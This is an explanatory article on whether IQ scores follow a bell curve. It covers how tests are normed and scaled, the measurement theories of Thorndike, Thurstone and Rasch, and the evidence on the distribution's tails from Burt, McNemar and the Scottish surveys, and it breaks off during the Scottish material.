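# The distribution of human intelligence: whether IQ follows a bell curve, and what its tails say about a ceiling on minds

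## What an IQ score is and what a bell curve claims

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score that compares a person's performance on a set of mental tests with that of other people the same age. Test makers set the average at 100. Most people score close to that, and scores become rarer the further they are from it in either direction, so a chart of many people's IQs is shaped roughly like a bell. Schools, clinics and employers have used these scores for about a century, and people now commonly picture intelligence itself this way, with most minds near the average, a few very able ones, and almost nobody beyond them. That picture may come partly from real differences between people and partly from how psychologists build the scale, and telling the two apart requires some technical concepts.

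### What the tests have in common

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on all the others, even ones that look quite different. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reviews the evidence since then, and the finding has held up well. The psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found positive correlations in every one, including studies by researchers who said they had found no general factor.

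The correlations between tests are modest. *Pathfinder*, a paper on a short game-like test of general ability, reports an average of about 0.30 across more than 460 datasets, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Many people are therefore good at one kind of test and middling at another. But because the correlations are all positive, statisticians can extract a single factor that the tests share. Psychologists call it *g*, for general factor, and it accounts for about 40% of the differences between people across a varied set of tests. The rest comes from talent for a particular type of test, narrower skills, and measurement error, such as the effect of having a good day.

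*g* is a statistical finding, and nobody knows what produces it. Godfrey Thomson, another early researcher, showed how the same pattern of correlations could arise without a single general ability. But Deary and colleagues report that when a large group of people takes two different sets of tests, the two *g* factors correlate highly, so people's ranking does not depend much on the choice of tests. An IQ is usually the total score on one such set. It estimates *g*, but it also reflects some specific skill and some error.

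### From right answers to an IQ

A test first produces raw scores, such as the number of items a person got right or the time she took. A raw score of 41 means nothing unless we know how other people did. *Norming* converts raw scores into IQs by comparing them with the scores of a reference sample.

The oldest version of the idea comes from Paris. The local school board had asked Alfred Binet to identify children who might need help, and in 1905 he and Théodore Simon published a scale of 30 short tasks, in order of difficulty, for ages 3 to 12. A child who did as well as the average six-year-old had a mental age of six, whatever her actual age. In 1912, as Richardson, in *Understanding Intelligence*, a book critical of IQ testing, recounts, the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing the mental age by the actual age. The result is the *ratio IQ*:

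ratio IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ actual age

A ten-year-old who performs like a typical twelve-year-old gets a ratio IQ of 120. The formula works for children but not for adults. Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban (2025), in *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, note that raw scores on intelligence tests typically rise through childhood, peak in early adulthood and then decline. A forty-year-old with a ratio IQ of 180 would have to perform like a typical 72-year-old, who would be expected to score lower than a typical forty-year-old.

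Modern tests report a *deviation IQ*, which drops mental age and states a person's standing among people of the same age. Its unit is the *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their mean (technically, the square root of the average squared distance from it). One SD is 15 IQ points, so

deviation IQ = 100 + 15*z*

where *z* is the number of SDs by which the person stands above or below the mean for their age.

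Test makers calculate *z* in two ways. In the linear method, they subtract the average raw score from the person's raw score and divide by the SD of the raw scores. As Timmerman and colleagues explain, this changes the units but not the shape of the distribution, so lopsided raw scores give lopsided IQs. The normalising method uses ranks. *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment* describes the steps: test makers sort people into five-year age bands, rank the raw scores within each band, convert each rank to a percentile, and find the point on a bell curve with the same percentile. Someone who outscores 84% of the band is one SD above the mean and gets 115. Someone who outscores 97.7% gets 130. The paper describes this as the protocol for the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the best-known IQ tests, as well. This method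 produces a bell-shaped distribution of IQs almost regardless of how the raw scores were distributed.

A ratio IQ of 180 and a deviation IQ of 180 therefore mean different things. For a five-year-old, the ratio score means performing like a typical nine-year-old. How rare that is depends on how widely mental ages vary among five-year-olds. If ratio IQs at that age followed a bell curve with an SD of 20, a score of 180 would lie 4 SD above the mean and about 1 child in 31,600 would reach it. A deviation IQ of 180 directly describes a person's standing relative to others. It is 5.33 SD above the mean, and the bell curve predicts that about 1 person in 21 million will reach it.

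Every test also has a *test ceiling*, the highest score it can record. On Binet's first scale, a child who passed everything had a mental age of 12, so a six-year-old who did so would have had a ratio IQ of 200 and an eleven-year-old 109. Later tests can measure higher ability, though perhaps not as high as their largest scores suggest. The Gifted Development Center, which advocates for gifted children, has complained that tests provide no norms beyond the third or fourth SD, an IQ of 145 or 160. The fifth edition of the Stanford–Binet, a descendant of Binet's scale, has an extended score with a theoretical upper limit of 225, according to Ruf's bulletin *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*. On the bell curve, about one person in 25 quadrillion would score that high, and since far fewer people than that have ever lived, the figure can't have come from counting test-takers.

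### The normal curve and what it predicts

Many curves look like bells. The *normal distribution* is one exact shape. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, its height at a score *x* is

f(x) = [1 ÷ (σ√(2π))] × e^(−(x − μ)² ÷ 2σ²)

For deviation IQ, the mean μ is 100 and the standard deviation σ is 15. The exponent is negative and proportional to the squared distance from the mean, so doubling the distance quadruples the exponent. The curve's height therefore falls rapidly toward zero, but it never reaches zero at any score. The share of people in a range of scores is the area under the curve over that range.

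| IQ | Distance from the mean | People the curve predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | within 0.67 SD | about half |
| 85 to 115 | within 1 SD | 68% |
| 130 or above | 2 SD or more | 1 in 44 |
| 145 or above | 3 SD or more | 1 in 741 |
| 160 or above | 4 SD or more | 1 in 31,600 |
| 175 or above | 5 SD or more | 1 in 3.5 million |

The curve is symmetrical, so the same figures apply below the mean, with 1 person in 44 scoring 70 or below and 1 in 741 scoring 55 or below. Scores become rarer by a larger factor with each further 15 points from the mean. A score of 145 or above is 17 times rarer than one of 130 or above, 160 or above is 43 times rarer than 145 or above, and 175 or above is 110 times rarer than 160 or above. The *tails* are the parts of a distribution far from its mean, which for IQ usually means beyond 3 SD. On a normal curve, the two tails together contain about 1 person in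 370.

The practice of using this curve to grade human ability goes back to Francis Galton, the English scientist who also founded eugenics. Goertzel's hostile history, *The Myth of the Bell Curve*, traces the curve from Abraham de Moivre's work on games of chance in 1733, through astronomers' measurement errors, to the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who applied it to human populations. Galton took it from Quetelet and used it in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) to divide men into grades of natural ability at equal intervals. More than half fell into the two grades nearest the average. One man in 4,300 belonged to grade F, one in 79,000 to grade G, and one in a million ranked above G.

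Galton had no intelligence test, so he calculated these numbers from the curve. He assured readers of *Hereditary Genius* that they depended on "no uncertain hypothesis". He was more candid in his preface to the 1892 edition, where he described applying the law to mental faculties by "working it backwards" to obtain a scale of ability. He added that the law needed a "more emphatic warning" against "its unchecked application".

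### Fat middles and fat tails

People sometimes say that intelligence has a fat middle. They might mean that most people are near average, which is already true of a normal curve, where about half of people score within 10 points of the mean. Or they might mean that more people are close to the average than a normal curve predicts. A distribution has *fat tails* when more people are at the extremes than the normal curve predicts. The same distribution can have both fat tails and a more crowded middle than the normal curve.

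Suppose that nine people in ten come from a normal curve with a mean of 100 and an SD of 13.4, and that the tenth comes from a wider curve with the same mean and an SD of 25. The SD of the whole population is still 15. About 52% of people score between 90 and 110, compared with just under 50% on a normal curve, so the peak is sharper. 1 person in 44 reaches 130, the same as on the normal curve. But 1 in 250 reaches 145, compared with 1 in 741 on the normal curve, and 1 in 1,200 reaches 160, compared with 1 in 31,600. There are fewer people between 70 and 90 and between 110 and 130 to make up for the extra people in the middle and the tails. Someone who checked this population only up to 130 would probably conclude that it was close to normal, and would then underestimate the number of people above 160 by a factor of 26.

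Statisticians usually measure such departures with two numbers, skew and kurtosis. *Skew* is the average of *z* cubed and measures lopsidedness. People below the mean lower it and people above the mean raise it, so a symmetrical curve has a skew of zero. Negative skew means a longer lower tail. *Kurtosis* is the average of *z* to the fourth power. It is 3 for a normal curve, so most software subtracts 3 and reports the result as *excess kurtosis*, which is about 1 for the invented population.

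Because kurtosis averages fourth powers, it mainly reflects the weight of the tails. A person 4 SD from the mean adds 256 to the sum being averaged, while a person half an SD away adds 0.06. Kurtosis carries virtually no information about how pointed the peak is, although teachers and textbooks long presented it as a measure of that. Westfall (2014) set out to correct this error in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P.*

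Kurtosis is also hard to estimate, because a few extreme scores can change the result a lot. Vidmar and Vratanar (2025), in *Severe problems with kurtosis*, drew 100,000 simulated samples of 30, 100 and 1,000 data points from each of five known distributions. When the distribution was strongly skewed, the great majority of their paired estimates of skew and kurtosis fell very far from the true values, even with 1,000 data points. They conclude that a reliable estimate of kurtosis takes thousands of data points, so an estimate from a few hundred test-takers deserves little trust.

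### What "IQ is normally distributed" can mean

The statement that IQ follows a bell curve can mean three things. It can mean that reported scores follow one, which is often true because the test maker normalised them. It can mean that the underlying ability, *g*, would follow a bell curve if someone could measure it in equal units. That is much harder to establish, since it requires 15 points to stand for the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale, which is in dispute. Or it can be a claim about causes, that a person's ability is the sum of many small, independent influences, and sums of that kind tend towards a normal curve.

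None of these guarantees the others. Normalised scores look normal even if the ability behind them is badly skewed, and an ability can follow a bell curve without being the sum of many small causes. Goertzel repeats an old remark that the curve became so widely accepted because experimenters think it is a mathematical theorem and mathematicians think it is an experimental fact.

The confusion does most harm when people argue from the curve that the best human minds must already be close to a limit. Their reasoning is roughly that almost everybody scores fairly near 100, very few people reach 145, and hardly anyone reaches 160. Nobody seems to stand as far above the most able people as those people stand above the average. If much greater ability were possible, they argue, someone among billions of people ought to have it.

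Such a limit would be a *natural ceiling*, an upper bound on intelligence regardless of what tests can measure. The modest version of the argument covers only human brains, while a far more ambitious one covers any mind. Evidence for a limit on human brains does not necessarily apply to other minds. Galton did not claim to know of a ceiling, and wrote in *Hereditary Genius* that natural ability reaches "from one knows not what height".

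## Does the bell shape come from people or from the test?

Test makers influence the shape of the IQ distribution when they choose the questions and again when they convert the answers into IQs. To learn how the ability itself is distributed, psychologists would need a scale with equal units, and they have argued for a century about whether they have one.

### How a current test arrives at an IQ

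The fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-V) is for children aged 6 to 16. A psychologist gives the child subtests, such as vocabulary, visual puzzles and remembering digits, and adds up the points on each. She then uses a table for the child's age to convert each raw score into a *scaled score*. According to the *WISC-V Interpretive Report* from Pearson, the test's publisher, scaled scores have a mean of 10 and an SD of 3, and run from 1 to 19. The highest possible score on a subtest is therefore 3 SD above the mean.

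Next, the psychologist adds up the scaled scores on seven subtests and looks up the total in another table, which gives the Full Scale IQ. A child who was exactly average on every subtest would total 70 and get an IQ of about 100. The child in a sample *WISC-V Score Report* totalled 67, which corresponds to an IQ of 97 and the 42nd percentile. Pearson's *WISC-V Technical Report 1* explains that supplementary scores also start from a sum of scaled scores. The ordinary tables are of little use for a child who scores 19 on several subtests. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) provided additional tables for such children after requests from the National Association for Gifted Children.

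Test makers derive these tables from a norming sample. For the newest adult test, the WAIS-5, they tested people in 2023 and 2024 and matched the sample to the census on five demographic variables, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 Overview Brochure*. A person's score also depends on the comparison group. Pearson's *WAIS-5 Sample Score Report* (2024) has an extra column that compares the person with people aged 20 to 34, whatever her own age. A seventy-year-old could be average for her age but well below average in that column, with the same answers.

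A test maker can build such tables by the linear method, which keeps the shape of the raw scores, or by ranks, which forces a bell. The choice makes a large difference when the raw scores are lopsided. Suppose that they have a mean of 20, an SD of 10 and a long upper tail. (The figures below are for a log-normal curve, which means that the logarithms of the scores follow a normal curve.)

| Share of people outscored | Raw score | IQ by the linear method | IQ by ranks |
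|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 7 | 80 | 70 |
| 16% | 11 | 87 | 85 |
| 50% | 18 | 97 | 100 |
| 84% | 29 | 113 | 115 |
| 97.7% | 46 | 139 | 130 |
| 99.87% | 74 | 181 | 145 |

Both methods put everyone in the same order. The linear method, though, places someone who outscores 97.7% of people 39 points above the mean, and someone who outscores 2.3% only 20 points below it. Ranking places both of them 30 points from the mean, so a reader who saw only the last column couldn't tell that the raw scores were lopsided.

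According to the account of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test mentioned earlier, ranking is the Wechsler method. But ranking each subtest doesn't guarantee a perfect bell curve for the total, which also depends on how the subtest scores are related. *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, Akbay's critical history of the field, reports that the IQs in David Wechsler's 1958 standardisation had a longer tail at the low end. Wechsler noticed this but thought the departure from the normal curve was too small to matter in practice.

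### How the choice of questions shapes the raw scores

Raw scores often look like a bell before anyone ranks them, but that shape also depends on the test maker's choices. Suppose a test has nine one-point questions that get steadily harder, so that 90% of people pass the easiest, 80% the next, and so on down to 10%. If nobody who fails a question passes a harder one, exactly a tenth of people get each score from 0 to 9, and the distribution is flat.

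Now suppose that half of people pass each question, and that anyone who can do one can do them all. Half the population scores 0 and the other half scores 9. Finally, suppose that half of people pass each question, but passing one has no bearing on passing any other. Nearly half of people score 4 or 5, and only 1 in 512 gets everything right. The scores form a fairly good bell curve, although the total doesn't measure any general ability. The same population could produce all three distributions.

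The questions on real tests vary in difficulty and correlate only weakly with one another, usually less than whole tests do. Most people therefore answer some correctly and miss others, so their total scores cluster in the middle. If a test maker includes too many easy questions, scores cluster near the top, with a tail toward the low end. Too many hard questions make scores cluster near the bottom, with a tail toward the high end.

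Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's scale for American children to make the Stanford–Binet, used this freedom. He and a colleague tested almost 2,300 children from 1910 onwards and analysed the results of 905 of them. According to Akbay, Terman removed questions that were too hard or too easy for an age group and obtained a nearly symmetrical distribution. In 1916 he treated this as evidence that children's intelligence varies continuously, with no sharp line between the bright and the dull. He was more careful by 1937, when he and Maud Merrill wrote that the only available way to make a scale with equal units was to assume that intelligence follows a normal curve, which left them "having to assume the answer in advance". The psychologist Quinn McNemar observed in 1942 that test makers could obtain many different distributions by adjusting the difficulty of the questions.

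Measurement error also pushes scores towards a bell shape. Luck, tiredness and lapses of attention raise some people's scores and lower others' by roughly symmetrical amounts, which hides part of any lopsidedness in the ability. If ability had a skew of 1 and error made up 30% of the variance (the squared SD) of the scores, the scores would have a skew of only 0.59, assuming the errors were symmetrical and unrelated to ability.

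### Thorndike's equal units and the charge of circularity

Edward Thorndike, an educational psychologist at Columbia University's Teachers College, made the first large attempt to separate the distribution of intellect from the effects of the test. *The Measurement of Intelligence*, by Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues, reports research from 1922 to 1925 in which they tried to measure intellect in what they called truly equal units.

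To find the shape of the distribution of ability, we need units to measure ability in, but we can't work out those units without assuming a shape. Imagine six tasks that 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55 percent of people can do. The pass rates give us the order of difficulty, but not how much harder each task is than the next. If ability is spread evenly across the population, all the steps are equal. If ability follows a normal curve, the step between the two hardest tasks is 2.4 times as large as the step between the two easiest. Both shapes fit the same pass rates, so we can't use them to tell which shape is right.

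Thorndike and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing many tests whose makers had not aimed at a normal curve. Any one test might have distorted units, but they expected the distortions to differ between tests, so the shape that best fitted all of them was probably the true one. They also combined repeated tests of the same people to check that the bell shape remained when there was less error. They concluded that pupils within a single school grade, from the sixth to the twelfth, are very close to normally distributed. They had an independent reason to expect this, since schools place pupils in grades roughly by ability and the mistakes in placing them have many small causes.

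The argument is weakest where it assumes that the distortions in different tests cancel out. Most tests add up many loosely related questions of mixed difficulty, which tends to produce a bell curve whatever the test maker intended. If all the tests share a bias, comparing them won't reveal it.

Thorndike and colleagues then used the school grades to work out how much ability a point on each test represented. On the Haggerty examination, the ten points from 80 to 89 came to 9.5 equal units and the ten from 150 to 159 came to 20.9, so a point near the top represented more than twice as much ability as one in the 80s. When they rescored children aged 11 to 14 in these units, the scores in each age group were also close to normal. This wasn't guaranteed, because the twelve-year-olds who took one of the tests came from every grade from the third to the eighth, and a mixture of normal groups need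 not be normal. The result is decent evidence that one scale makes scores roughly normal within both grades and age groups, at least in childhood.

The results for adults were less consistent. The scores of 51,620 native-born white men drafted into the US Army, converted into equal units, had a longer upper tail. On a different army examination, given to 63,647 enlisted men, the skew disappeared after conversion. Both samples left out officers and many men who couldn't read, and Thorndike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tests or the groups caused the difference. They provisionally concluded that adult intellect has some positive skew, perhaps because abler people gain more after the age of 14. They also warned against using bodily traits as a reason to assume a normal distribution, because weight, lifespan and chest girth are all clearly skewed.

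Later psychologists remembered the bell curve but forgot the doubts about it. The British psychologist Cyril Burt objected to this in *Is Intelligence Normally Distributed?* (1963, reproduced on the website abelard). He found Thorndike's results suspicious because statistical tests had shown a closer fit to the curve than chance variation between samples would normally allow. His more important complaint was about Thorndike's followers in Britain. When a distribution turned out not to be normal, they tended to declare that the units could not be truly equal, and by that reasoning no data could count against the normal curve.

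Burt was right about the rule. He then insisted that only surveys could settle the question, and his own survey of schoolchildren showed longer tails than the normal curve. But survey results have to be expressed in some unit. Burt used British versions of the Stanford–Binet and rescaled the scores to an SD of 15, which doesn't make every point represent the same difference in ability. A follower of Thorndike could still have blamed the long tails on the scale, and Burt had no independent measure of ability to disprove it.

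### Thurstone's absolute scaling

In 1925 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a method, later called *absolute scaling*, that at least made it possible to test the assumption of a normal curve. It requires two groups, such as people of two different ages, who have answered some of the same questions. The researcher assumes that ability is normal within each group and converts each question's pass rate into a difficulty, measured in SDs above or below that group's mean. She then plots the difficulties for one group against those for the other. If both groups are normal on a common scale, the points fall on a straight line. The slope shows how the spreads of the two groups compare, and the line's position shows how far apart their means are. If the points form a curve instead, the two groups can't both be normal on any single scale.

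Some of Thorndike's data show how this works. He and his colleagues gave four sets of tasks to 189 candidates for college entrance and 240 college graduates. A person passed a set by getting at least 20 of its 40 tasks right. The table shows the pass rates converted into difficulties by Thurstone's method.

| Set of tasks | Candidates who passed | Graduates who passed | Difficulty for candidates | Difficulty for graduates | Difference |
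|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 81.5% | 95.4% | −0.90 SD | −1.68 SD | 0.8 SD |
| O | 48.1% | 77.1% | 0.05 SD | −0.74 SD | 0.8 SD |
| P | 27.5% | 56.7% | 0.60 SD | −0.17 SD | 0.8 SD |
| Q | 3.7% | 22.9% | 1.79 SD | 0.74 SD | 1.0 SD |

Sets N, O and P were each 0.8 SD easier for the graduates, as we would expect if both groups were normally distributed with equal spreads and means 0.8 SD apart. Set Q doesn't fit as well, but only seven candidates passed it, so chance could easily explain the mismatch. Thorndike and colleagues assumed a somewhat different curve for the graduates, and four sets of tasks are too few to tell which curve fits better.

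Thurstone's method assumes that the questions measure the same ability in both groups. It also assumes that a scale on which the groups are normal is the right scale, and no plot can check that. If we stretched the upper part of the scale, so that the distances between high scorers grew, both groups would become skewed, but every pass rate would stay the same and the data would fit the new description equally well. A straight line shows that a scale exists on which both groups are normal, but not that the units on that scale are equal.

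### Item response theory and the exponentiated scale

Many modern test makers use *item response theory*, a family of models that predict the chance of a particular person passing a particular question. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of them in 1960. If θ is the person's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the question, then

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − b))

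where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. With one more unit of ability the chance is 73%, and with two more it is 88%. Each additional unit multiplies the odds of passing by 2.718, wherever on the scale the person starts.

The model has a major advantage over Thurstone's because a researcher can estimate the difficulty of the questions without assuming anything about how ability is distributed. She can also check whether real answers follow the model's formula. It seems she could then place everyone on the θ scale and see whether the distribution is normal.

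But the θ scale is not the only one that fits the answers. Take three people with abilities of 0, 2 and 4, and replace each ability with e raised to that power. The abilities become 1, 7.4 and 54.6. Do the same to the difficulties of the questions. If *T* is the new ability and *D* the new difficulty, Rasch's formula becomes

P(correct) = T ÷ (T + D)

A question with a difficulty of 2 on the old scale has a difficulty of 7.4 on the new one. The weakest of the three people still has a 12% chance of passing it, now calculated as 1 ÷ (1 + 7.4), and the other two still have chances of 50% and 88%. The order of the three people hasn't changed, and neither have the predictions about their answers. But the middle person used to be halfway between the others, and now she is 6.4 units above the weakest and 47.2 below the strongest.

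Exponentiating θ changes the shape of the distribution. Suppose ability on the θ scale is normal, with a mean of 2 and an SD of 1. Converting θ to IQ by the linear method gives our three people scores of 70, 100 and 130. Converting the exponentiated abilities the same way gives them 89, 95 and 140. About 69% of the population is now below the mean, and the skew has risen from zero to about 6.2. Someone who started from the exponentiated scale would conclude from the same test answers that intelligence has an enormous upper tail.

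The American test theorist Frederic Lord discussed this freedom in 1975 in *The "Ability" Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*. Exponentiation is only one example. We can stretch or squeeze the ability scale in any way that keeps people in the same order, and if we rewrite the formula to match, it will predict the same answers as before. So we can't learn which scale has equal units by fitting a model to test answers. Researchers may prefer θ because its formula is convenient, but that is a weak reason to believe that ability is normally distributed on that scale and not on the other.

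### Whether any test has equal intervals

An *interval scale* is one on which equal differences in score stand for equal differences in the thing measured, as with temperature in Celsius. Defenders of the Rasch model argue that the θ scale is also an interval scale, and that Lord's freedom is less troubling than it looks because most of the alternative scales would need much more complicated formulas. On the θ scale, if one person is 2 units above another, her odds of passing each question are 7.4 times his, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on which questions they got.

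The more ambitious defence relies on *additive conjoint measurement*, a theory that the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. Physicists can show that length is a quantity by laying rods end to end. Mental abilities can't be combined this way, but Luce and Tukey proved that combining objects isn't necessary. If two factors jointly produce an outcome, the order of the outcomes can be enough to show that both factors have an additive structure. For a test, the factors are the person's ability and the question's difficulty, and the outcome is the chance of a correct answer.

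The order has to meet several conditions. As an example of one, suppose Ann has at least as good a chance on question 2 as Ben has on question 1, and Ben has at least as good a chance on question 3 as Carl has on question 2. If chances depend on ability minus difficulty, then Ann must have at least as good a chance on question 3 as Carl has on question 1, because adding the two inequalities cancels out Ben's ability and the difficulty of question 2. Real people might violate this condition, so the claim that ability is a quantity has testable consequences. If the conditions hold, along with some technical ones that require sufficiently fine-grained levels of ability and difficulty, the additive scale is fixed except for its zero point and the size of its unit. The Rasch model meets the ordering conditions automatically, so its supporters argue that a test that fits the model measures ability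 on an interval scale.

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has been the most persistent critic of this argument. He objects that psychologists usually assume mental abilities are quantities and start measuring them without first finding out whether they are. Akbay draws on Michell's 1997 work to explain what is missing. On the classical view of measurement, a length of ten metres is made up of ten one-metre lengths. Nobody has shown that an IQ of 120 is made up of smaller amounts of intelligence in this way. People could be ranked by ability even if the differences between them had no definite size.

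In 2008 Michell also pointed out that the Rasch model's units depend on people being inconsistent, sometimes failing questions that are easy for them and passing ones that are hard. If a test were so precise that everyone passed every question below their ability and failed every question above it, the answers would reveal only the order of the people and the questions, not the distances between them. This is odd, because improving an instrument shouldn't destroy the evidence for its units. A defender of the model can reply that the inconsistency is part of how people solve problems and not just noise in the instrument, but would then have to explain why the size of a person's lapses should be the proper unit of intelligence.

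Even complete success with conjoint measurement would not rule out the exponentiated scale, because two factors that combine by subtraction on the θ scale combine by division on the exponentiated one, and the same observations support both. Rasch wrote his model using division. Choosing subtraction makes θ an interval scale, but this choice is partly a convention, and it means only that equal steps have equal effects on the logarithm of the odds of passing. That is a sound definition of a unit, but it may not be what people have in mind when they ask how much more intelligent one person is than another.

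Scientists have escaped similar circles before. Akbay notes that the readings of early thermometers depended on pressure as well as temperature, and that physicists improved the instruments and the theory of heat together until each supported the other. He argues that intelligence research never found such support, because psychologists validated tests against older tests or against school results that depend on similar skills, and he concludes that the whole field is circular. The lack of equal units doesn't justify so broad a conclusion, since a test can rank people accurately and usefully without them. But he has a strong case about the bell curve, because psychologists still have no accepted theory of intelligence from which they could work out how to space the scale.

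### Questions that survive the choice of scale

Stretching the scale doesn't change anything that depends only on ranks, such as who scores higher, how many people can solve a given problem, or whether the people who do best on one test also do best on another. Some comparisons between groups don't depend on the scale either. If no single scale gives both ten-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds a normal distribution of scores, that is because of the children and the questions, not the choice of units.

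Researchers can also look for bumps, places where unusually many people have similar scores. A test maker could flatten any bump by stretching the scale at that point. But if several tests with different questions all showed a bump in the same place, and their scales were smooth everywhere else, it would be far-fetched to blame the units of every test. A separate cause that affects those particular people, such as a medical condition, would be a better explanation.

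The tails allow a similar check. Even a norm table made by ranks can't force the far tails to be normal, because a norming sample contains too few people there. In a sample of 2,000, the normal curve predicts fewer than three people with IQs of 145 or above. The test maker must set the scale from the many people in the middle and extend it outwards by some assumption. Someone who later tests a much larger population can count how many people score 145 or above and compare that with the curve's prediction.

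An excess of very high scores would show that the normal curve and the extended scale can't both be right. There might be more extraordinarily able people than the curve predicts, or a point might represent less ability at the top of the scale than in the middle. Counting test scores can't distinguish these explanations, but measures with a true zero, such as how many digits a person can remember, may help.

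The same problem affects the argument for a natural ceiling, which depends on how far the most able people stand above everyone else. In the Rasch example, the strongest of the three people is as far above the middle one as the middle one is above the weakest. On the exponentiated scale, the upper gap is more than seven times the lower one. Changing the scale doesn't change the strongest person's answers or how rare they are.

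## How well the curve fits: the middle and the low end

To test how well the normal curve fits, researchers need scores that have not already been adjusted to match it, and a sample that includes people who are hard to reach, such as children in institutions. Few studies come close to meeting both requirements. Those that do suggest that the curve describes most people well but badly underestimates how many have very low scores.

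### English and American schoolchildren

Burt's 1963 paper, which abelard reproduces, pooled several surveys covering a total of 4,665 English schoolchildren who had taken British versions of the Stanford–Binet. More than 10% had IQs below 80 and only 7.7% had IQs above 120, whereas a normal curve centred on 100 would put about 9% in each group. Burt then removed every child whose low score might have had a mainly non-genetic cause, such as an injury at birth. That left 4,523 children, with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15.

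The remaining scores still had too sharp a peak and too many people in both tails for a normal curve. The skew was −0.22 and the excess kurtosis was 0.92. Scores were also slightly more spread out in the lower half than in the upper half (SD 15.4 versus 14.8). Burt calculated that if intelligence were normally distributed in the population, the odds against a mismatch this large would be well over a million to one. But he pointed out that a smaller survey, with nobody below 60 or above 150, would have fitted the normal curve well.

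Burt got a better fit from the Type IV curve, one of the curves that the English statistician Karl Pearson had devised for data that aren't normal. It has a single peak, leans to one side, has heavier tails than the normal curve and never reaches zero in either direction. It adds two adjustable numbers to the normal curve's mean and SD, and these set the lean and the weight of the tails.

Extra adjustable numbers almost always improve a fit, so a small improvement would mean little. This one was large. On the chi-squared measure of misfit, where zero is a perfect match, the normal curve scored 107.3 and Type IV scored 18.2. Burt also tried Type VII, a symmetrical curve with heavy tails. With his numbers, its height at a distance of *d* IQ points from the mean is approximately

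height = peak height × (1 + d² ÷ 1,950)^(−5.8)

At an IQ of 40 or 160, this curve is about seven times as high as the normal curve, relative to the peak. Its misfit was 23, so nearly all of the improvement came from the heavier tails rather than the lean. Burt then used Type IV to estimate how many children have IQs above 175, but he had to extend the curve beyond the scores he had observed.

### Whether to believe Burt

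Hans Eysenck, another British psychologist, reprinted the paper in 1973 as *Is Intelligence Distributed Normally?* Burt had died by then, and critics soon accused him of inventing data. Leon Kamin, an American psychologist, noticed that some correlations in Burt's studies of twins raised apart had stayed the same to three decimal places while the number of twins grew. Leslie Hearnshaw, Burt's biographer, concluded in 1979 that Burt had fabricated some of his results. Later writers defended Burt, arguing that carelessness could explain much of the evidence against him.

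The best-known charges against Burt concern his twin studies, but his 1963 data on the distribution also have problems. He pooled surveys from different periods, and he decided which low scores had non-genetic causes, which nobody could have judged reliably at the time. The result also supported a theory he already held, that intelligence depends on many genes with small effects and a few with large ones. He said this should produce a Type IV curve. *Destruction of the Normal Paradigm*, a history of the movement away from the normal curve, calls his work on the distribution of intelligence "controversial". His figures are much more credible where somebody else's data agree with them.

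Quinn McNemar's data partly do. McNemar analysed the scores of just under 3,000 American children who had taken both forms of the 1937 Stanford–Binet. Burt quotes the figures, but they come from McNemar's 1942 book, so a reader who distrusts Burt can check them there.

| Sample | Skew | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Burt's children, after screening | −0.22 (± 0.04) | 0.92 (± 0.07) |
| Stanford–Binet, Form L | 0.03 (± 0.05) | 0.35 (± 0.09) |
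| Stanford–Binet, Form M | 0.03 (± 0.05) | 0.30 (± 0.09) |

The figure after each ± is a standard error, which shows how much the estimate would typically vary between samples. The American scores also had heavier tails than a normal curve, but the excess was about a third as large as Burt's. The American scores had no detectable skew, and McNemar described the IQs as "approximately normal in distribution".

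Burt objected that McNemar's sample was missing children from the low end. The testers had gone to average schools, which left out children in institutions, and the sample had only about a third as many children of unskilled labourers as it should have. He was probably right that a complete sample would have had a longer lower tail.

The heavy tails in the American data may come partly from how the test was scored. The 1937 Stanford–Binet still gave ratio IQs, which can be more spread out at some ages than at others, and pooling ages with different spreads produces heavy tails even if scores are normally distributed at every age. If half the children came from ages with an SD of 13 and half from ages with an SD of 19, the excess kurtosis of the whole sample would be 0.39, slightly more than McNemar found. The same effect could explain some of Burt's result, but it could explain all of it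 only if the SD for half of his children were almost twice the SD for the other half.

### Almost every eleven-year-old in Scotland

On 1 June 1932, teachers gave an intelligence test to nearly every child in Scotland who was born in 1921. The Scottish Council for Research in Education wanted to know how many children were "mentally deficient" and how intelligence was distributed among the rest, according to Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1932*. The Council repeated the survey in 1947 with 70,805 children born in 1936. Deary (2013) writes in *An intelligent Scotland* that many people in Britain feared national intelligence would decline because poorer families were having more children, and that researchers used the second survey to test this.

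Deary, Thorpe and colleagues (2003), in *Population sex differences in IQ at age 11*, describe the first survey in detail. Teachers tested 87,498 children, over 95% of those born in the target year. The survey missed deaf and blind children, anyone absent on the day, a few private schools and some schools that received too few copies of the test. The ledgers for three areas have since gone missing. Godfrey Thomson, the critic of Spearman's general factor, designed the test. Children had 45 minutes to answer its 75 questions, which included analogies, proverbs, arithmetic and codes. When psychologists retested 1,000 of the children individually on the Stanford–Binet, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.8.

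Johnson, Carothers and Deary (2008), in *Sex Differences in Variability in General Intelligence*, used both surveys to examine the shape of the distribution and found that it was clearly not normal. The mean was 100, but the most common score was about 105, and scores varied less in the higher range than in the lower.

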